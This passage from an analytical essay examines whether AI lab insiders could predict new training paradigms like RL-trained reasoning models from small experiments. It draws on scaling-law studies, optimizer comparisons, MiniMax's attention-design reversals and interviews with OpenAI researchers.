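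The longest tested extrapolation among the 2026 studies comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small networks, not language models, with RL to play the games Starpilot and Craftax. They predicted results at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest runs used in the fit.

Average game score was a poor basis for these forecasts because the points a game awards don't rise smoothly as a player improves. The researchers compared pairs of trained players on the same game levels, counted how often each one scored higher, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo rose steadily with compute. At 10 times the compute, the forecast was slightly too high in one game and slightly too low in the other. At 100 times, the forecasts were quite accurate for so large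 a jump. They were too high in both games by about 80 points, so the predicted player would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time.

In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies and then discovered that entering a dungeon gave more reward. While they were learning to reach the dungeon, they stopped fighting, so they didn't need a bigger network to hold both skills, and the smaller one could practise more for the same compute. A test that stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations would have favoured the smaller network, even though the larger one did better at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every RL task, since the shape of the curve depends on what the task rewards and the order in which a model learns it.

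Shen and colleagues give another reason to expect a good result on one model to improve on the next. They trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. At high RL compute, ranking the models by loss almost perfectly matched ranking them by score (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The pattern also appeared in versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

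This fits Brown's view that o1's method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. If the same pattern holds for frontier models, a lab could run RL on several of its existing models and use their pretraining losses to estimate what the same RL would do for its next model. But the chess models are tiny, and nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

### What OpenAI could have extrapolated in late 2023

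All of these studies came after the result that convinced Brown. As late as 2025, after o3's release, Epoch AI wrote in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. OpenAI's researchers may have had private curves, but no established formula to compare them with.

They could still have saved copies of a model during RL, tested each one and plotted its score against compute. If the scores rose steadily, the later studies suggest that extending the trend to two or three times the compute on similar maths problems would have been fairly safe, provided that training stayed stable. Extending it to a hundred times the compute would have been a gamble. They could not have worked out from early scores alone where the scores would level off or how well the gains would carry over to other tasks.

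By September 2024, OpenAI had published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the other against the compute the finished model uses to think about each answer. OpenAI described the improvement as smooth in both cases but left the numbers off the compute axes, which are logarithmic.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated distances along the charts' compute axes from the spacing of the marks. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more RL training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. RL training therefore added about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly half the 30 points added by thinking. At the RL rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

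A later OpenAI chart supports the first of these slopes. Over four tenfold increases in RL compute, three during o1's training and one more for o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, which is again about 16 points per tenfold increase. Extending o1's line by another factor of ten would have predicted o3's maths score quite well. This is the best public evidence that a frontier lab could forecast the next step of the reasoning paradigm from the previous one, though it concerns one kind of test and a method that had already worked.

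Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much anyone can conclude from the slopes. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an older RL algorithm. So the factor of 10,000 may describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 rather than RL in general. The next model might beat the extended curve because the recipe had improved, but an insider couldn't tell by how much from the old runs alone.

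In late 2023, it would have been easier to measure how scores rose with thinking time than how they rose with RL training, because researchers can let a trained model think for longer and record its scores without training it further. A small prototype could have shown that extra thinking kept helping, even before OpenAI knew how far RL training would scale. Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer thinking, which RL had taught them to use well. If so, a small test could have revealed much of what was new about o1.

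Proving the training method didn't need a huge run either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a closely related model developed for general use, is higher, at about 20% of the pretraining cost, or $1 million. Two other reasoning models needed less than 1%, but they had first learned from examples written by existing reasoning models, so they are poor evidence of how much compute it takes to discover the method.

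The low cost of early RL runs also made part of RL's later growth easier to predict. A lab using 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining could increase RL compute about 27-fold before the two matched, and a lab at 20% could increase it fivefold. In a January 2025 passage that Epoch AI quotes, Amodei said that labs were still spending so little on RL that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. An insider who knew how small the first successful runs were could expect several rapid increases without knowing where the growth would stop.

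Those increases would then add much more to a model's total training compute. If RL and pretraining each account for half of the total, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies it by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord reads a chart from xAI as suggesting that Grok 4 had reached that equal split by July 2025. With the total rising that much each time, labs could not keep multiplying RL compute by ten every few months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last perhaps a year before it slowed towards the growth rate of total training compute, which was about fourfold a year at the time.

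## When a small test gives the wrong answer

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss and Meta's forecasts of long RL runs were both for recipes that already worked. The third premise of the argument for early warning, that small runs can be used to predict how a method will perform at scale, is less certain when the method is new. A new method's gain may fade as models grow, or the method may have a defect that nobody notices until a model is large. In both cases, insiders expect too much. A new method may also do nothing in a weak model and a great deal in a strong one, so insiders who see it fail in small tests expect nothing from it. This error is worse for early warning because the method they dismissed could be the next paradigm.

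### A gain that fades as models grow

By 2025, researchers had proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and often reported that these optimizers trained language models twice as fast. Yet few developers of large models had switched. The notable exception was Moonshot, which used Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains were real by comparing eleven optimizers, including AdamW and Muon, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

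Wen and colleagues suspected that many earlier teams had compared a carefully tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one. Several of those teams had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe. When Wen's group changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast. A team using the old settings as its baseline could have measured a twofold gain from an optimizer that was no better than AdamW.

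Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. Doing this for every large model would have taken too much compute, so they worked out which settings needed to change with model size and fitted a formula to predict the best values at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

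They then measured each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW, which is a compute multiplier measured in tokens of text instead of compute. The best speed-up was 1.4 for the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the benefit no longer showed up on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten tests and the Muon model 67.0%. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters Muon would finish with a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

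The amount of text also affected the ranking. Muon did best with up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also flip during a run, because the learning rate falls towards the end and some optimizers gain more from this than others.

Other researchers dispute that Muon's gain has to fade. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, measured a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned the smallest model, then adjusted its settings for larger ones by setting the learning rate according to the shape of each matrix and reducing weight decay as the model got wider. When they left both settings unchanged, the speed-up quickly disappeared. When they used a rule that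 works well for AdamW, it fell below 1.1 times in the largest model. The same optimizer can therefore appear to give a lasting gain or almost none, depending on how a team adjusts its settings for larger models.

The dispute is harder to settle because a small difference in measured loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Loss falls very slowly as compute increases, with an exponent that may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute (0.02 / 0.05), which is as large as Muon's whole gain.

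*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traced the fading gain to weight decay. In a modern transformer, the direction of a matrix matters much more than its size, because normalization layers cancel most of the effect of size. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one, so weight decay indirectly controls how fast the matrices change direction by limiting their size. The researchers replaced this indirect control by fixing both the size of each matrix and the length of each step.

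With that change, Muon kept a speed-up of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for that comparison by hand. The 2025 forecast may still have been right about ordinary Muon. A forecast from a fitted curve applies to the recipe that researchers tested, and they may improve that recipe before they train a model of the forecast size.

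### A defect that appears only at scale

In full attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. MiniMax tried to avoid this with lightning attention, in which the work grows only in proportion to length. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes tests of several hybrid designs in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The company chose a hybrid with one layer of full attention for every seven of lightning attention, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with the same design. But the company's later model M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer.

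Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that the small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, reasoning, maths and long documents. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to find one piece of information to know what to look for next.

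MiniMax describes this weakness without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or at what model size it first appeared. One likely reason the small tests missed it is that small models do badly on such tasks with either kind of attention, so the tests can't show which design is better.

The team developed proxy metrics, measurements that took less compute and were meant to predict performance on the hard tasks, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on these metrics. Sun still didn't know whether the metrics would stay predictive at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had thought to measure. Finding out would have taken a lot of compute, which efficient attention was meant to save. While training M1 with RL, the team had also run into serious errors caused by limited numerical precision, to which this kind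 of attention is especially sensitive.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2, which let some layers use only the most recent part of a text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares one such model with full attention after pretraining:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Maths (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
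| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A team that had stopped after the first three tests would have adopted the sliding-window design, which needs less compute. The design's defect depended on the length of the text rather than the size of the model, and it also affected some practical tasks after further training. The full-attention model fixed 54.7% of the software problems in one benchmark, compared with 50.2% for the sliding-window model. On simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the full-attention model scored 32.5% and the sliding-window model 21.0%, though the sliding-window model did better on the retail version.

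Sun thinks MiniMax's timing was part of the problem. Models learn early in pretraining to retrieve information from far back in a text, and MiniMax added sliding windows after that stage, when further training could hardly change how the model did this. The result is therefore weak evidence against models that use sliding windows from the start. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention once the model could learn to ignore tokens it didn't need. Sun had said that this feature had nothing to do with MiniMax's problem. Insiders at the two labs would have formed opposite views of the same basic idea, each with good experimental evidence.

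### A method that needs a better base model

A small test can also make a good method look useless. Brown claims, for example, that reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. He told the Latent Space podcast that a pigeon won't get much better at chess even if it thinks for a thousand years. Its hosts go further and suggest that OpenAI needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o before it could build o1, but they call this hypothesis "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it by removing those steps.

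The way RL works gives a reason to expect a threshold. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 models, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The update depends on how each attempt compares with the others:

signal = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

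| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

Suppose each new base model is ten times as likely to solve a problem as the last. RL would look hopeless on the first two models, weak on the third and very promising on the fourth, even though the base models had improved at a steady rate. Researchers can make this change less abrupt by adding easier problems or making more attempts.

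*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RL consistently failed to improve AIME scores in DeepSeek's early tests, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion. A lab that had stopped after the small models would have rejected the method behind one of the best-known reasoning models.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because other teams soon succeeded with 7-billion-parameter models. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three trained with RL directly from a base model. These models solved between 36.7% and 56.4% of AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained the same way.

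Two of these three started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had already specialised for maths. Several other small models in the survey started from versions trained to imitate R1's answers, so they depended on a large reasoning model that already worked. Even R1's base model was trained on a lot of written reasoning. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but the web pages it collected included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

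*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. Two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, received the same RL training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

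Before any RL, Qwen was already much more likely to check its work and to abandon a failing approach. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits and repeated the RL, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, but meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Llama also caught up when the researchers continued its pretraining on maths text selected for the same habits. So a model's training data can matter as much as its size, at least for this game.

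RL can also improve small models outside maths. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-following version of the model scored 57.0%, so most of that gain was available without this training. A newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 62.8% after RL, which again suggests that a better base model can make up for having fewer parameters.

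Some reported successes were probably noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on R1's outputs. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the replication found no significant improvement, and only one of the models improved reliably across all the tests. The AIME 2024 math test has only 30 problems, so if a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, its score on a single attempt at the whole set has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

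The evidence supports Brown's view that the method needs a suitable base model, but it doesn't establish a fixed minimum size. None of these studies trained GPT-2, so his example remains untested. With modern training text, a model of GPT-2's size might learn a narrow task such as Countdown, even if it could never become a useful general reasoner.

A small test can fail to give early warning if a lab tries a good idea before its base model is strong enough for it to work. The researchers record a failure and move on, and a year later the same training code works on a better base model. Progress then looks sudden even to insiders, and those who have worked on the method longest may be the most sceptical, because they remember the failed experiments. A rival that tries the idea on a stronger model could see the first evidence that it works before the lab that invented it does.

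### Ways to catch these errors

The most direct safeguard against a gain that fades as models grow is to test at several sizes. This revealed the drop from 1.4 to 1.1 in the optimizer study, but it took a lot of compute. By the usual rule of thumb, the longest run at 1.2 billion parameters used nearly 700 times as much compute as the shortest at 130 million. Reliable rules for adjusting the settings can reduce the compute needed for tuning, but not for the large run itself. Testing at several sizes also can't rule out a defect that appears just above the largest size tested, which is why Douglas wanted labs to keep making runs near the frontier.

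Fitting a curve to each method's results across several sizes, instead of picking the method with the highest score in a single test, can help a lab spot crossovers, where the method that does worse in small runs does better in large ones. This takes little extra compute if the lab has already made the runs, but it needs enough of them to measure small differences in slope. A curve doesn't help with a method that has no effect at any tested size, because there is no trend to extend. MiniMax also could not have foreseen the problem with multi-hop reasoning from a curve of average benchmark scores if none of the benchmarks required it.

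Retesting old ideas on new base models addresses the problem Brown describes. With RL, this takes fairly little extra work because the lab already has the new model. Before a full RL test, researchers could let the model try each problem many times and check whether it ever succeeds, and whether it notices its own mistakes. If it never does, they can wait for the next model. But the work grows with the number of failed ideas, and someone has to remember why each one failed. Researchers also can't tell from a second failure whether the method will work with the next model, in five years, or never.

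In June 2026, eight months after M2 came out, MiniMax returned to efficient attention with a thorough second attempt. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-authored, presents a new design in which a small added component scores every block of 128 tokens. Each group of attention heads then uses only the 16 most relevant blocks, or 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. For a text of a million tokens, this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of about 28.

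This time the team tested the design in a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token, and included the kinds of long-text tests that had revealed the weakness of the sliding windows. After training on 3 trillion tokens, the sparse model scored 77.5 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 75.0 for full attention. The researchers also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention late in pretraining. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for the full-attention model.

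By the rule of thumb, pretraining the models for this comparison took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than SmolLM3's whole main run and about 13% of M2's pretraining. A test this large saves compute on average only if it lowers the chance of a failed final run by more than about 13 percentage points. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), MiniMax used the design in M3, which has about 428 billion parameters and sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Lai and colleagues mention a remaining gap in retrieving information from long texts. Since the new design differs greatly from lightning attention, its success doesn't show that the earlier rejection was a mistake.

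### Predicting a score and predicting a new ability

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score may not show what new things the model will be able to do. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, which gives it a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 60%, the benchmark score rises sharply, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

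*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RL with checkable rewards only makes a model more likely to use reasoning paths already present in the base model. If that is right, a lab could partly predict the results of RL by sampling its base model many times and seeing which problems it ever solves. But the experiments covered models available in early 2025 and can't establish what much longer RL training will do. An occasional success is also of little use to someone who can't recognise the correct answer among 64 attempts, so for that person, a model that is usually right on the first try has a new ability, even if its base model could occasionally solve the same problems.

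How much each skill improves also depends on which tasks the RL covers. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. On a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek says it did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. An insider who knew which tasks the RL covered could have predicted that difference better than someone with only the maths curve.

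Some abilities may carry over to more tasks than the training tasks suggest. Brown disputes the common view that reasoning models improve only where a computer can check the answer. He points to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and says the models do extremely well at this even though there is no simple way to score a report. OpenAI's researchers had reason to hope for such a product from the early maths results, but they couldn't use those results to predict how good it would be.

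## Whether researchers recognise an important result when they see it

The fourth premise of the argument for early warning is that researchers will recognise what a small run's result means. Even an accurate result may give no warning if they misread it. At OpenAI, some researchers saw the importance of the early reasoning results, while others still doubted it after Brown was convinced in autumn 2023.

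### Access, belief and grasp

To recognise an important result, researchers must be able to see it and know how the run was done. They must also accept that the effect is real and not due to a bug, a weak baseline or luck, and understand what will follow if the method keeps working with far more compute.

While OpenAI was developing o1, under the codename Strawberry, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats a remark from someone familiar with the rules: "You either had everything or nothing." An OpenAI employee who gave an opinion about o1 in early 2024 could therefore have read the model's chains of thought or known little more than the codename.

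Other researchers knew about the work and believed in it, but overlooked a major benefit. Brown told Latent Space that many of them saw RL mainly as a way to learn more from the same data, because they thought OpenAI would run out of good training text before it ran out of compute. Brown says the reasoning models did turn out to be more data-efficient. But letting them think for longer also had the same effect as an enormous increase in training compute.

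A researcher who expected only data efficiency would have predicted better models that people used in much the same way as before. They would have had no particular reason to predict models that give better answers when they run for minutes instead of seconds, or a surge in demand for chips to run them.

Brown's earlier research had prepared him to look for this effect. In the games he had worked on, including poker, letting a program think before it acted improved its play as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Similar evidence had been public since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over each move, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that it was noticeably worse than the top humans if it had to move instantly. But its search method didn't work even for poker, so there was some reason to think the method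 was useful only for certain board games.

AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Some RL researchers considered this an impurity and tried to build systems that learned everything from scratch. Brown thinks this is partly why they overlooked what a model could learn from huge amounts of human text. After GPT-3 succeeded without RL, many people lost faith in RL. Both results were published, so lack of access can't explain either mistake.

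### The debate over o1

Even after the result that convinced Brown, people at OpenAI argued about whether reasoning was a big deal, whether it would work outside the areas they had tested, and whether the company was focusing on it too much. They also argued about taking scarce compute from other projects, which Brown calls a controversial decision that made some people unhappy. A colleague who played down the result might have doubted the evidence or been protecting another project, and it would have been hard to tell which.

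Some of the doubters also had a reasonable argument, which was that pretraining and post-training were already producing better models. Chen recalls in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that people asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind reasoning, which he calls "a very unpopular bet at the time" in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*.

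One researcher left for a competing lab after OpenAI discovered the method but before it announced o1. The researcher later told Brown that the Strawberry models hadn't seemed that important and that OpenAI had been making too much of them. When o1 came out, the researcher's new colleagues were alarmed and changed their whole research agenda to focus on reasoning. The researcher began to think it might be a big deal only after that.

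This story is the clearest evidence that someone can know about an important result without recognising its importance. The new colleagues had no inside knowledge and saw the importance of o1 almost immediately. But they had better evidence, since they could try a working model and look at OpenAI's charts of its scores. Nobody has said how much the departing researcher had seen. The story is also second-hand, and Brown, who tells it, was on the side that turned out to be right.

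Lightman and Akkaya also say they lacked conviction at first, but researchers can doubt a method early on and still recognise an important result when they see it. Akkaya says the path was "definitely not obvious to me for the longest time". Lightman became convinced when the scores rose and the model's reasoning changed, as he should have if he was reading the evidence well. The fourth premise only requires researchers to change their minds when they see good evidence, even if they were wrong beforehand.

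OpenAI's leaders did recognise the result and put much more compute into the work. Brown credits them for this, and it is the best evidence for the fourth premise because their decision mattered most. However, he also says they had long believed something in this direction had to work and had kept investing despite early setbacks. If they would have funded reasoning research whatever the experiments showed, their support is not evidence that they could interpret the experiments. The large increase in funding after autumn 2023 is more convincing, since it followed the result.

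The leaders made this commitment before the models were very useful to customers. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek remembers o1 as "kind of cool with puzzles" and thinks reasoning models became practical only with o3, which could use tools. He also says nobody he knew of at OpenAI had predicted how quickly ChatGPT would spread. Researchers who correctly predict how a method will improve a model's abilities can still misjudge how the public will use the model.

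Wei's technique for the Olympiad model met similar doubts. Brown told Sequoia Capital that people remained a little sceptical even after it had produced strong evidence, though more of them were getting excited. Brown wanted to bet on a gold medal, while the colleague saw no real chance of one, so an outsider who spoke to both in the same week would have heard opposite forecasts.

### How much one promising result is worth

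Sceptics inside a lab have statistics on their side, because most promising results don't lead to a new paradigm. Suppose a lab has 300 projects and 1% of them, or three, will become paradigms. A promising early result appears in 90% of those three and in 10% of the other 297. On average, that gives 2.7 true signals and 29.7 false ones. The chance that a project with a promising result will become a paradigm is therefore:

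2.7 / (2.7 + 29.7) ≈ 8%

The researchers then test the promising projects again at a larger scale. If the second test is independent of the first and just as reliable, the same percentages apply to the projects that remain.

| Promising results in a row | Future paradigms remaining | Other projects remaining | Chance that a remaining project is a paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 297 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 29.7 | 8% |
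| 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 88% |

Each promising result multiplies the odds that a project is a future paradigm by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. An insider who has seen one such result should still bet heavily against the project, but one who has seen three should bet on it. However, a future paradigm has only a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of passing all three tests, so a lab that drops a project after a single failure would lose more than a quarter of its future paradigms.

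Chen gave the figure of 300 projects for OpenAI. The other figures are invented, and 1% is probably too high, since it would mean three new paradigms from a single list of projects.

Real tests also aren't independent. If a new method looks good because the old one was badly tuned, it may look good at the next size for the same reason. Suppose a project that passed the first test by mistake has a 50% chance of passing each later one, instead of 10%. Two promising results then give a probability of only 14%, and three give 23%. Repeating a test is much more informative if another team does it with a freshly tuned baseline and different tasks.

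Surprising results are also stronger evidence. If only 1% of unsuccessful projects would ever produce a certain result, seeing it once raises the probability of success from 1% to about 48%, slightly more than two ordinary promising results would. This may be why the backtracking, which Lightman had doubted he would ever see, affected him so strongly. The same behaviour would have been weaker evidence by 2025, when Gandhi and colleagues found a small model that often corrected itself before any RL.

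To judge whether a result is important, researchers need to know how often failed projects produce similar ones. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Chen and Pachocki describe finding many new directions and promising ideas "that all seem to be working out", and trying to understand how to compare them. If nearly every idea looks promising, an insider learns little from seeing that a particular one does.

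According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki asks whether the lab understands a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it before he gives it a large share of compute. A high score in a small run is not enough to answer any of these questions. A team may need to work out why the score rose before it can say whether a bigger model will benefit.

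### False alarms and abandoned bets

OpenAI has had at least one well-documented false alarm. In late 2022 its engineers began work on a model called Arrakis, which would have let the company run ChatGPT more cheaply. It was partly sparse, meaning only some of the network processed each input. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* says the sparse design worked well in early tests, but soon after training of the large model began in spring 2023, the team saw that it wasn't good enough. They spent a month trying to fix it before the leadership cancelled the project.

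The Information, which broke the story of the cancellation of OpenAI's Arrakis model, reports that the model ran less efficiently than OpenAI had expected. The Decoder and Meyer (2023), in Fortune, both rely on its reporting, so all three articles give the same account from unnamed sources. If that account is accurate, an OpenAI employee who had seen only the small tests would have had good reason to predict that Arrakis would succeed.

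The failure of Arrakis didn't show that sparse models were a bad idea. Kimi K2 and MiniMax's M2, both released in 2025, use only a small share of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's design may have been flawed, or it may have made a mistake in training, and the public accounts don't explain which. An insider could have wrongly expected Arrakis to succeed in early 2023, then wrongly concluded from its cancellation that sparse models were a bad idea.

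Orion, the model OpenAI hoped would become GPT-5, was disappointing but not a complete failure. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, each run took months, produced new problems and fell short of what the researchers wanted. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that Google employees were also disappointed with their next Gemini model.

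OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) called it the end of an era, because Altman had said it would be the last model the company built in the old way. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, though an insider could easily have mistakenly concluded after GPT-4.5 that pretraining had little left to give. Chen says that people have declared pretraining dead many times, and that researchers found a way past the obstacle each time.

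People can also overestimate a method that works. In Latent Space's interview, Nair says people inside OpenAI were convinced that RL was the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most things people can. He also discusses why a gold-medal result at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, didn't lead to AGI. The researchers were right that RL would be important, but he says reaching a famous benchmark mattered less than they had expected.

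A bet that a lab abandons before its outcome is known is harder to classify. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview with McGrew, OpenAI halted its robotics and games teams to concentrate on language models, a decision he considers critical but painful. The games research had been successful, and its program for the video game Dota 2 helped convince the company that more scale could solve hard problems. An abandoned project's early results therefore weren't always misleading, and a forecaster who counted every such project as a false alarm would underestimate how well insiders recognise important results.

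### Why interviews make recognition look easier

Journalists and podcasters interview the people behind o1 because o1 succeeded. In the example with 300 projects, about 30 unsuccessful ones had a promising early result, and each probably had someone who was sure it would work. Hardly anyone asks those people when they became convinced. A listener hears from the two or three researchers who turned out to be right, and may conclude that researchers usually recognise an important result when they see it.

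Brown says the best research is "obvious in retrospect" but can be hard to recognise at the time. Chen likewise says that reasoning now seems obvious. In a video transcribed by FindTube, an OpenAI researcher says that progress in mathematics surprised everyone, "including us". The researcher describes a workshop debate on whether scaling language models would help to solve major open problems. About 80% of the audience initially said it was impossible, and about eight months later a model was starting to do research-level mathematics.

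Later success can also change how people describe earlier work. When the hosts of Latent Space asked why Sutskever's first attempt at reasoning hadn't worked, Brown replied that in many ways it had, because later researchers built on it. He may be right, but the attempt hadn't produced a reasoning paradigm, and someone judging it in 2022 could fairly have called it a failure. If o1 had also failed, few people would now describe that first attempt as an early sign of progress.

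Research culture also makes conviction harder to interpret. Chen says researchers have good months and bad months and must not let strings of failures discourage them. A lab needs researchers who can persist, because a method such as reasoning may take years to work. But if good researchers habitually persist through failure, their persistence is weak evidence about whether a project will succeed.

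Forecasts written down before the outcome was known would be far better evidence than interviews. A lab could ask researchers to estimate the probability that each project will still help at ten times the compute, then check how often projects rated at 80% succeed. OpenAI came close to this when it recorded its predictions of GPT-4's test scores before training ended. No lab has published such a record for its research projects, so outsiders cannot measure how well researchers recognise important results.

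### Which insiders are well placed to judge

Researchers are best placed to recognise an important result if they have seen the same method tested at several scales and know about similar projects that failed. They can tell whether the benefit grows or shrinks with scale, and they have some idea of how often projects with equally good early results fail. At a large lab, the people with this knowledge are probably a few leaders of the scaling work and some senior members of the project.

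Research leaders such as Chen and Pachocki see more projects than anyone else, which helps them judge how unusual a result is. But even ten minutes on each of 300 projects would take 50 hours, so they must rely on the teams' own reports for most projects. The people running an experiment can read thousands of the model's answers and may spot a change that doesn't show up in the average score. But they also want their project to succeed, and if they have tried only one size of model, they don't know what happens at the next size.

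The people who build a lab's tests can help check this enthusiasm. Chen warns that a team can train a model on problems very similar to those in a benchmark and get a high score that doesn't carry over to other tasks. He favours keeping the people who create evaluations separate from those who improve the models, so that the evaluators have an incentive to find weaknesses. A result that holds up in their tests deserves more confidence than one measured only by the project team.

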